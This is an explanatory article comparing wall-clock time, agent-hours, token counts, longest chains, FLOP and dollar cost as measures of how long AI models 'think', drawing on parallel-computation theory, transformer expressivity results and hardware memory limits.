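# Wall-clock hours, generated tokens and floating-point operations as measures of machine thinking time

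## What "thinking for hours" can mean

Developers of AI systems often describe the effort behind an answer by how long the model "thought", whether for seconds, minutes or hours. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and had earned enough points for a gold medal. The blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a thread in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the model with two of the company's earlier systems, the reasoning model o1 and the web-research tool Deep Research: "o1 thought for seconds. Deep Research for minutes. This one thinks for hours."

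Brown did not say what he was counting, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) pointed out that he gave no technical details of the computation. He probably meant wall-clock time. This reading is mostly supported by a later interview with the team, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The researchers entered the first day's problems at about one in the morning and waited four and a half hours for the output. But Brown also said in the interview that the effort involved "scaling up parallel compute", with several agents, and that the team would probably not go into much detail about the techniques. So an undisclosed number of copies of the model were probably running during those hours. The wall-clock figure is also imprecise as a measure of time per problem, because a session covered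 three problems. The interviewer spoke of "a hundred minutes", which is closer to the time for each one.

"Hours" can also mean the time taken by a whole batch of tasks, or an amount of computing. ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, reported in 2024 that o1 took 70 hours on 400 tasks, which is ten and a half minutes per task if the tasks ran one after another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses the hundreds of mathematics preprints that OpenAI released in October 2026, each of which used on average "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Here the hour is a unit of computing. The paper estimates the three hours at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Spread over three hours of actual time, that would be 93 to 1,850 tokens a second.

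### One token after another

A token is often a short word or part of one. Gschwind's *AI*, an article on the cost of running models, describes how a language model answers a question. The model first processes all the question's tokens in one step. It then computes one new token from all the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. Each step needs the token from the step before, so the steps cannot overlap. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding chips does not easily remove this constraint. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 20 seconds to write a thousand tokens and about five and a half hours to write a million.

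Most of a model's "thinking" is this writing. A reasoning model writes reasoning tokens before its final answer, in which it breaks the problem down and tries different approaches. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, a response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. OpenAI hides their text from the customer but counts and bills them as output. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A programmer can choose how much effort the model should make, or set a thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens it may write. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, it returns no visible answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, a little over eight minutes of writing at 50 tokens a second.

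Running several copies of the model at once can get more work done without a longer wait. Each copy is called a thread and generates its own sequence of tokens. The threads may each attempt the whole problem independently, and a program then picks the most common or highest-scoring answer. They may also divide the work. In Lian and colleagues' method, the model writes a short outline of subtasks, one thread works on each subtask without seeing the others, and the model then continues from the combined text. A thread that can use tools, such as a search engine or a program it has written, is usually called an agent.

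### What each measure counts

**Wall-clock time** is the elapsed time from start to finish, regardless of how many machines or threads are running. It is how long a person waits for the answer. It depends on the hardware, since a faster system generates the same text in less time. It also includes time spent waiting for tools to finish, when the model may be generating nothing.

**Agent-hours** are running time summed over all threads. A hundred threads that run for two hours make 200 agent-hours. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of agents, computes a similar sum, the time taken by every model call and tool call, and divides it by wall-clock time. A result of 1 means roughly that nothing overlapped, and a result of 100 means that the parallel run was a hundred times as fast as doing everything in turn. Agent-hours still depend on hardware speed, and an agent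 that waits an hour for a slow program adds as much as one that writes for an hour.

**Total tokens** are all the output tokens of a run, across all its threads. The count for a given text does not depend on the speed of the machine, so it is easier to compare between laboratories. It leaves out the size of the model, although a token from a large model takes far more arithmetic than one from a small model. It also leaves out the order in which the tokens were generated, so a million tokens may be one long argument or a thousand short attempts at the same problem.

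**The longest chain** captures that order. It is the longest sequence of tokens in a run in which each step had to wait for the one before. Lian and colleagues combine a version of it with total tokens in a single ratio:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number of tokens in the longest thread and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number in all threads combined. The ratio is zero when one thread writes everything and approaches 1 as the work spreads over more threads. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to time. It draws a run as a diagram with an arrow from each operation to every operation that uses its output. The slowest path through the diagram sets the wall-clock time, while the total work is the sum over all operations. The longest chain therefore leaves out most of the work in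 a heavily parallel run. For example, ten thousand failed attempts made alongside the successful one do not lengthen it.

**FLOP**, or floating-point operations, are the individual additions and multiplications a model performs. The number per token depends mostly on the model's active parameters, the weights it uses to produce that token. A FLOP count therefore puts large and small models on one scale, which a token count cannot do. It doesn't show the order of the operations, and it doesn't determine how long a run takes, because a chip must also fetch the weights from memory. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) estimates the time for each stage of a run as the longer of its arithmetic time and its memory-traffic time. Outsiders need the number of active parameters to calculate FLOP from tokens, and companies often keep that number secret.

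Developers often disclose how much money they spent instead. In September 2026, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). For ten earlier results, OpenAI gave a figure of less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) reported this figure in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but complained that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

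A dollar figure of this kind is usually a token count multiplied by a price. OpenAI calculated the $2,000 at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, although an internal version of a different model, Astra, did the work. Willison also had to use another model's price to estimate the cost of the 300 billion output tokens that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes and several other problems together. They would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but an internal model generated them, and OpenAI had not published its costs. Prices also include a profit margin and change from month to month, so the same computation can cost very different amounts a year apart.

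### A four-hour run with one thread and with a hundred

Suppose that a thread generates 50 tokens a second without pause, that each token takes 200 billion FLOP, and that a million tokens cost $50, the price implied by Willison's sum. The first two are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table compares one thread running for four hours, 100 threads running for four hours each, and one thread running for 400 hours.

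| Measure | 1 thread, 4 hours | 100 threads, 4 hours | 1 thread, 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 4 hours | 4 hours | 400 hours |
| Agent-hours | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| Total tokens | 720,000 | 72 million | 72 million |
| Longest chain | 720,000 tokens | 720,000 tokens | 72 million tokens |
| FLOP | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
| Money | $36 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

A developer could truthfully say of either four-hour run that the model thought for four hours, even though the second used a hundred times as many agent-hours, tokens and FLOP as the first. Counting agent-hours, the developer could also truthfully say that the hundred threads thought for 400 hours. Conversely, four agent-hours spread over 100 threads take only 2.4 minutes of wall-clock time.

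The table assumes that the hundred threads work independently. If they exchange results, the longest chain of consecutive steps can pass from one thread to another, but it still cannot exceed 720,000 tokens, the most that can be generated one after another in four hours at this speed.

The runs in the last two columns have the same agent-hours, tokens, FLOP and cost. (Real FLOP would differ somewhat, since a token late in a very long text takes more arithmetic than an early one.) They differ only in the length of their longest chain and in wall-clock time, by more than two weeks. No single number fully describes a run. Wall-clock time and total tokens together describe it much better, and a developer can publish both without revealing anything about how the model works.

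### Comparing a run with people and with shorter runs

People who hear that a model thought for hours tend to draw one of two conclusions, and each raises a different question about how to measure thinking time.

A model's thinking time is hard to compare with a person's because a model can run many threads at once, while a person is something like a single thread. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alexander Wei, who led the olympiad work, said that a grade-school problem takes someone good at math a couple of seconds, an olympiad problem an hour and a half, and a piece of research about 1,500 hours. A hundred threads working for four hours could be compared with one person's afternoon or with 400 hours of a team's labor. Brown remarked in the same interview that a model which thinks for 1,500 hours also needs 1,500 hours to test. That is true if the hours are wall-clock time, but a hundred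 threads get through 1,500 agent-hours in 15 hours.

Token counts offer another way to compare machine and human working time. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, and uses millions for a task that would take an hour. The finding so far covers only cybersecurity and software engineering, with wide variation around the trend, so it is weak evidence for claims about mathematics.

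To compare a model's runs at different thinking budgets, researchers plot an accuracy curve, which shows the share of problems the model solves at each budget. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, contains an early and much-copied example. It showed accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, rising steadily with computation. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so a straight line would mean that every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. AISI cautions that if accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

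Many such curves cover budgets that a single thread could use up in minutes. To predict what a run of several hours should achieve, one has to place it on the horizontal axis, which requires knowing what the axis measures. OpenAI described its axis as "more time spent thinking (test-time compute)", as if the two were the same, but its own results show how they can differ. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common answer of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. A thousand attempts use roughly a thousand times as many tokens as one, but on enough machines they need take little more time. Brown has since argued, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that evaluators should replace single scores with curves of performance against computation. Yet in the slides of his Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (Brown,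 2026), he still recommends plotting "Score vs Compute/Time", without choosing between the two.

The choice of measure can change the prediction. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line, by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in time or tokens, and has been measured on single threads running for up to six minutes, or 18,000 tokens at the speed assumed above. Both four-hour runs in the table last 40 times as long as the longest measured run, so the trend in clock time predicts a gain of 16 points for each. The trend in total tokens also predicts 16 points for the single thread, but it predicts 36 for the hundred threads, which together generate 4,000 times as many tokens as the longest measured run. Both predictions assume that the line stays straight far beyond the last measurement, which is doubtful. For the hundred threads, 16 is probably too low, since the extra attempts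 can catch some problems that one thread misses, and 36 is probably too high. Brown notes in his slides that parallel attempts save time but use computation less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning.

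## Theory of parallel computation: total work and the longest chain

Computer scientists have compared one long computation with many short ones since at least the 1960s, when engineers argued over whether to build faster processors or join several together. Their standard model measures total work and the longest chain, as above, but counts steps of any kind, not only tokens. Westrick's *Lecture 2 Notes* (2025), from a New York University course, call the total number of steps the work, $W$, and the number of steps in the longest chain the span, or depth, $D$.

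Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, apply the model to the training of reasoning models. When a language model writes, one token is a natural choice of step, so $W$ is the total number of tokens and $D$ is the longest chain. Besta and colleagues find that writing tokens one at a time takes up most of the wall-clock time. A second model that only scores the finished answer can usually read it in a single pass, so an answer that took 10,000 sequential steps to write takes one step to read.

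Work and depth depend on the method as well as the problem. One can add a million numbers by keeping a running total, which takes 999,999 additions that must be done one after another. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of additions, but they fit into 20 rounds.

### Limits on the speed of a parallel run

Suppose that $p$ processors, or $p$ threads, each complete one step per unit of time, and that they need a time $T_p$ to finish all the work. If they share the work sensibly, then

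$$\max\left(\frac{W}{p},\, D\right) \;\le\; T_p \;\le\; \frac{W}{p} + D$$

The lower limit holds however the work is shared. The processors complete at most $p$ steps per unit of time, so $W$ steps take at least $W/p$. The steps of the longest chain must run one after another, so the time cannot fall below $D$ even with unlimited processors.

The upper limit holds whenever no processor stays idle while a step is ready to run. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, and Pollett (2022), in *More Multithreaded Algorithms*, both give a short proof. Each unit of time in which all $p$ processors are busy completes $p$ steps, so there are at most $W/p$ such units. In every other unit at least one processor is idle, so every ready step is running. The longest chain of unfinished steps must start with a ready step, since otherwise an earlier unfinished step would make the chain longer.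 Each of these units therefore shortens the longest chain by one step, which can happen at most $D$ times. Adding the two counts gives $W/p + D$. The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one, since the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger.

The table below shows the limits for a run with $W$ = 1,000,000 and $D$ = 10,000. The last column treats each step as a token and each processor as a thread that writes 50 tokens a second.

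| Processors | At least (steps) | At most (steps) | Time at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 33 to 37 minutes |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3.3 to 6.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 3.3 to 3.7 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 3.3 to 3.4 minutes |

Going from 10 to 1,000 processors multiplies the hardware by a hundred but cuts the time only about tenfold. The thousand processors could complete at least ten million steps in the time they take, so they sit idle at least 90% of the time. Doubling the number of processors nearly halves the time when that number is well below $W/D$, here 100, but hardly helps when it is well above. Chen advises programmers to aim for a $W/D$ about ten times the number of processors they have.

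The upper limit goes back to Richard Brent of the Australian National University. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a slightly tighter version, $D + (W - D)/p$. Dividing $W$ by this time gives the speedup over a single processor:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/p}, \qquad s = \frac{D}{W}$$

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, in which $s$ is the share of a program that has to run in sequence. Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were sequential housekeeping, such as moving data, and that better design might halve this share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. Parallel processors could then make a program at most five to seven times as fast. In the example above $s$ is 1%, so a thousand processors give a speedup of 91 and no number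 of processors can give more than 100. Amdahl's formula gives the lowest speedup in the range here because it assumes that nothing else runs during the sequential part, whereas other threads can often do useful work during a long chain of reasoning.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger machine usually enlarge the problem to fill the time they have instead of running the same problem. On problems enlarged this way, three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as they would have on one. AI developers can do something similar by adding threads to a run of fixed length, as in the four-hour example above.

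Real teams of agents do worse than these formulas predict. Brent ignored the time processors need to fetch data and communicate, but agents have to read one another's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes against a single agent. Even on tasks that split cleanly into independent parts, the speedup was significantly below the limit from Amdahl's law.

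Splitting work across threads can also increase the total work. On the 2025 AIME exam, Lian and colleagues' threaded model wrote 1.18 times as many tokens in total as in its longest thread, which suggests an 18% speedup. But a comparable model that wrote everything in sequence produced text only 1.03 times as long as that thread. The threaded model spent tokens on outlines, and its threads repeated some work because they had no access to each other's text. The ratio $W/D$ of a single run is therefore an unreliable guide to the time parallelism saves.

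*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves general limits for such teams. A team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because a single agent could play all the roles in turn. It can sometimes shorten the longest chain, but only by communicating more. For some tasks, even a lot of communication does not shorten the chain in the worst case.

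### Independent attempts

Some work has almost no chain at all. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts, that each attempt takes one hour, and that no attempt uses anything from another. All hundred attempts fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This formula does not depend on when the attempts take place. A hundred threads reach 63% in one hour, and a single thread reaches it in a hundred hours. The total work is 100 agent-hours either way, while the longest chain needed to solve the problem is a single attempt. But the single thread can stop at its first success, which lowers its average to about 63 hours, whereas the hundred parallel attempts all finish together and use the full 100.

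Each additional attempt helps less than the one before. Two hundred attempts bring the probability to 87%, and it takes 299 to pass 95%. The formula also assumes that someone or something can recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones. A program can check a formal proof, but finding the one correct proof among a hundred informal ones may take a mathematician a long time.

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts across a set of problems may have a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 43% of the set, and more attempts could never raise that above half. Attempts at the same problem can also fail together, for example when a model nearly always starts from the same mistaken idea. The formula with a single average rate is therefore usually too optimistic in practice.

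A thread that works for a hundred hours can build on its earlier work instead of making a hundred separate attempts. It can use what it learned from an early failure, or prove a lemma in the tenth hour that it needs in the fiftieth. Whether this helps more than fresh attempts depends on the problem and the model, and the formula for independent attempts cannot be used to predict which works better.

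### Fixed depth in one pass, more depth through writing

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, using the output of the layer below it, so the layers have to run in order. In a model with 100 layers, one pass is 100 layers deep, however long or difficult the question is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a formal version of this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The number of gates corresponds to $W$, and the length of the longest path from input to output corresponds to $D$. They proved that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce a single pass through a transformer if it can include gates that turn on when at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The number of gates grows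 no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations in a single pass.

The proof covers a model that answers immediately, but not a reasoning model that reads its own output as it writes. A result that has reached the top layer can go no further in the same pass. Once the model has written it down as a token, the next pass can take it in at the bottom layer and build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. The model writes the value of one gate per token, looking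 up the two earlier values that each gate needs.

Tokens add useful serial steps only if they carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered at once. A token count is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful serial steps, and repetition or padding can make the real number far lower.

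How much writing does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how its abilities grow with the number of steps:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states.
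- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li and colleagues' proof shows why a few steps add so little. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different texts, so a parallel machine can check them all at once for the consistent one instead of writing the tokens in sequence. A hundred tokens can form about 10³⁰ texts, which is far too many to check this way. Parallel guesses can in principle replace a chain of reasoning, but in general the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

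Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks, including working out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. On this task, models that had to answer at once usually scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, while models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle could learn the task. To check that the extra training data did not explain the difference, the researchers trained other models on the same intermediate results but made them answer without writing the results out. These models did worse, especially if they had few layers. Because the researchers designed the written steps, the experiment is good evidence about what depth makes possible but weak evidence about whether a model will find useful steps on its own.

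### Assumptions of the theorems and the case of mathematics

All these theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit, so a transformer with enough layers may still solve every instance of a "serial" problem that comes up in practice. The results also depend on idealized models. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows at most logarithmically with input length, and their 2023 constructions need slightly modified versions of two standard components. The claims that a single pass cannot do something rest on unproved conjectures about complexity classes. Proving that a transformer with the right weights can carry out a computation also doesn't show that training will produce those weights.

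The theorems also don't establish that a problem too long for one pass needs a long chain. For example, Li and colleagues call the shuffling task inherently serial because a fixed number of layers is probably not enough as the list of shuffles grows. But shuffles, like numbers, can be combined in pairs. Combining a hundred shuffles takes 99 steps, which fit into seven parallel rounds, so several threads could finish far sooner than one thread going through the list in order.

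*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is inherently serial only if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input length. The shuffling task is parallel by this definition. In the paper's Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning, progress requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

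The hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that even when a problem is serial in the worst case, a parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice or give a good enough approximation.

Their argument that mathematics is serial is suggestive but incomplete. They note that a grade-school word problem can be written as a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is among the hardest problems in P to parallelize. They infer that olympiad problems are probably serial too. But real grade-school problems have only a few steps, and the theorem concerns networks of unlimited size. They also cite measurements in which longer chains beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens. This evidence is more direct, but it concerns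 particular models and exams.

Research mathematics fits the hypothesis less well. Much of the work is searching for an approach, and checking a finished proof is usually far easier than finding one. Liu and colleagues exclude problems harder than P, for which they expect the amount of computation to matter more than its order. A difficult proof probably involves both kinds of work. The search for the right idea can run in parallel, but developing it may take a long argument in which each lemma depends on the last. Theory alone can't determine how much of a run like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, which used roughly 10,000 agents, had to happen in sequence.

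### When one number is enough

Describing a run takes at least two numbers, its total work $W$ and the length of its longest chain $D$. For independent attempts of a fixed length, the chance of success depends on the total work. For an inherently serial problem, it depends on whether the chain is long enough, and even a million short threads may make no progress. The time limits above also depend on both quantities. Two runs with the same $W$ and $D$ can still differ, because one may generate useful steps and the other repetition.

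One number is enough if a single thread generates all the tokens, because the total and the longest chain are then equal. It is also enough for independent attempts if the reader knows how long each attempt is, since the total then gives the number of attempts. Total work is enough to predict wall-clock time when there are far fewer threads than $W/D$, and the longest chain is enough when there are far more. Cost depends mainly on total work in either case.

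When a model runs on a single thread, its total work equals its longest chain, so an accuracy curve measured on single threads can't show which of the two produced the improvement. Only experiments that vary them separately can show which better predicts the result of a run with a hundred threads.

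## Measurements of hardware: from tokens to operations and seconds

In the theory of parallel computation, every step takes the same time. On real hardware, the amount of arithmetic and the time needed to generate a token depend on the model, the length of the text so far and the number of other threads on the same machine.

### From tokens to FLOP

*Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) explains that a model performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses to process a token. A token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The four-hour example above assumes 200 billion FLOP per token because its model has 100 billion active parameters.

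The model also has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, a process known as attention. This work grows with the length of the text. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the FLOP for one new token as

$$F = 2P + 4Lds$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the number of values that represent a token in each layer's attention, and $s$ the number of tokens already in the text. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and a $d$ of 8,192. Each earlier token therefore adds about 2.6 million FLOP. Attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once the text reaches about 53,000 tokens, and almost 19 times as much at a million tokens.

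*LEAP-LLM* (2026) adds up the cost of writing $n$ tokens after an input of $T$ tokens. If $P$ includes the weights of the output layer, the sum is

$$F_{\text{total}} = 2Pn + 4Ld\left(nT + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

The last term grows with the square of the output length, so one long thread takes more arithmetic than many short ones with the same total length. If Llama-3-70B wrote a million tokens in a single thread after a short question, the weights would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and attention would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸. If a hundred threads wrote 10,000 tokens each, the weights would take the same amount, but attention would take only 1.3 × 10¹⁶. The single thread would need more than nine times as much arithmetic in total. This example is hypothetical, since Meta built the model for much shorter texts. Developers can reduce the difference by having a model summarize its earlier work and continue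 from the summary, or by limiting attention to part of the text.

Reading the input also takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, plus attention, but it is much faster than writing because the model processes the whole input in one step. Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured the difference on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote 7.1 tokens for every token it read but spent 569 times as long writing as reading. Each token it wrote took about 80 times as long as each token it read.

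Agents often read far more than they write. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for Anthropic's model on the firm's main set of tests. Most of the input is probably the same text, counted again each time the model resumed work after using a tool. Providers store the results of earlier reading, so the model does not have to process all of that text again. Without this storage, reading would take roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic as writing, and counting only output tokens would leave out the arithmetic for reading.

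### Time spent fetching the weights

Counting FLOP alone overestimates how fast a model can write, because the chip must also read the model's weights from memory. NVIDIA's B200 chip can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, enough arithmetic for about 16,000 tokens a second from Llama-3-70B. But the weights occupy 140 gigabytes, and the chip can read only 8,000 gigabytes a second, so reading them for one token takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. A single thread can therefore write at most 57 tokens a second.

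*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) counts operations and memory accesses separately. To multiply a token's $d$ values by a square table of weights, a chip performs $2d^2$ operations and makes $d^2 + 2d$ memory accesses, or about two operations per number fetched. A 16-bit number is two bytes, so this is about one operation per byte. The B200 can perform 281 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time when it runs one thread.

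Token generation slows as the text grows because the chip has more data to read. A model keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to compute them again. For Llama-3-70B, the cache takes up 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, and the chip reads all of it for each new token. Singh calculates a top speed of 44 tokens a second at this length and 26 at 512,000 tokens, where the cache no longer fits on one chip. These are theoretical limits based on the chip's specifications, and real systems are usually slower. The limits also imply that a thread that keeps its whole text in context will write fewer tokens in its fourth hour than in its first.

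Kubwimana and Huang's measurements fit this account. On the Orin, models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters took about 24, 100 and 187 milliseconds per token. Reading the 8-billion-parameter model's 16 gigabytes of weights would take 78 milliseconds at the computer's rated memory speed, so memory traffic explains most of that model's time per token. Lengthening the input from 1 to about 4,000 tokens added only 3.1% to the time per token. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts time from input and output length, and its average error on 50 new questions was about half a percent. Token counts can therefore predict seconds very accurately when the model and machine are known and only one thread is running.

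### Many threads on one machine

A chip that has fetched a weight can use it for many threads before fetching the next one. This is called batching, and it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Batching raises throughput, the number of tokens per second the machine generates across all threads. But it also raises latency, the time each thread waits for its next token, because the chip does more work in each round.

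Batching does not reduce cache traffic per thread, because each thread has its own KV cache. According to Singh, Llama-3-70B's cache traffic overtakes its weight traffic at 427,000 tokens with one thread, but at only 1,700 tokens per thread with 256 threads. If each thread has written 10,000 tokens, then by the same formulas a B200 running one thread could generate at most 56 tokens a second. With 15 threads, about as many as its memory can hold, the limit for each thread falls by a quarter to 42 tokens a second, while the total rises elevenfold to about 630.

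Kubwimana and Huang measured a similar gain in throughput on the Orin, using a small reasoning model on the 2024 AIME exam. The model took 4,358 seconds to write 195,624 tokens one problem at a time. With a batch of 30 it took 398 seconds, an eleventh of the wall-clock time. Each thread slowed from 44 tokens a second to 21, however, so the same number of tokens took roughly twice as many agent-hours. The cost of hardware and electricity fell from 30 cents to about 3 cents per million tokens.

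Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, tried to combine arithmetic and memory traffic in a single measure:

$$\text{eFLOP} = \text{FLOP} + I \times \text{memory accesses}$$

Here $I$ is the number of operations a chip could perform in the time one memory access takes. They assumed batches so large that the memory accesses needed to fetch the weights, which are shared across the batch, could be ignored, and took the other hardware figures from the B200's specifications. They then measured the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from the AIME and other tests.

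By this measure, attention accounts for 10 to 1,000 times as much as the arithmetic on the weights once an answer is longer than 4,096 tokens. The 3.1% on the Orin is compatible with this because the Orin was running one thread, so fetching the weights took up most of the time, whereas in a large batch the caches dominate. The 10-to-1,000 range also includes memory traffic, which the 53,000-token threshold for Llama-3-70B leaves out.

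The new measure makes small models look less efficient. Qwen3-0.6B has only 1.2 gigabytes of weights but needs a 3.5-gigabyte cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B is more than fifty times as large, yet its cache for the same text is only 8 gigabytes. Taking memory into account when choosing a model reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, up to about 14 billion parameters, it was better to use extra resources for a larger model than for longer reasoning or more attempts. The threshold was 7 billion in another family of models, so neither figure is likely to apply generally. The measure also adds arithmetic time to memory time, although a chip can do some arithmetic while it accesses memory.

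### The same million tokens at different speeds

The table shows three ways for a model with 100 billion active parameters to write a million tokens. It leaves out attention, which would add most to the runs with one thread.

| Run | Wall-clock time | Agent-hours | Longest chain | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread at 50 tokens a second | 5.6 hours | 5.6 | 1,000,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 thread at 1,000 tokens a second | 17 minutes | 0.28 | 1,000,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
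| 100 threads at 50 tokens a second each | 200 seconds | 5.6 | 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A B200 at full speed could do all this arithmetic in 89 seconds, so memory and scheduling account for almost all of the 5.6 hours in the first row.

The two single threads could write the same text and reach the same answer. A plot of accuracy against tokens would correctly put them at the same point, whereas a plot against clock time would put them a factor of 20 apart. Tokens are therefore the better axis for comparing single threads on different hardware.

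### Adding chips to one thread and putting a price on waiting

Several chips can also work on the same thread. In a common method called tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips exchange partial results. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, timed this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and outputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model ran only about 1.7 times as fast on four NVIDIA GH200 chips as on one, so each token took roughly 2.4 times as much chip time. The smallest models ran more slowly on several chips than on one.

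Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chips lost time waiting for one another, but they call their analysis preliminary. Very large models probably gain more from extra chips, and they need several just to hold their weights. Still, the result is a reason not to convert chip-hours into thinking time by simple division.

The method of reasoning also affects how many seconds a token takes. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, compared independent attempts with beam search, in which a model extends several partial solutions by one step, a second model scores them, and only the best continue. In beam search, unlike independent attempts, every step has to wait for the scores of the one before, so the same number of tokens can take longer. The researchers therefore gave tokens and time separate prices:

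$$U = a - \lambda_T T - \lambda_L L$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, $T$ the number of output tokens, $L$ the wall-clock time, and the two $\lambda$s are the prices. For each question, a program estimated the value of $U$ for every method and chose the highest.

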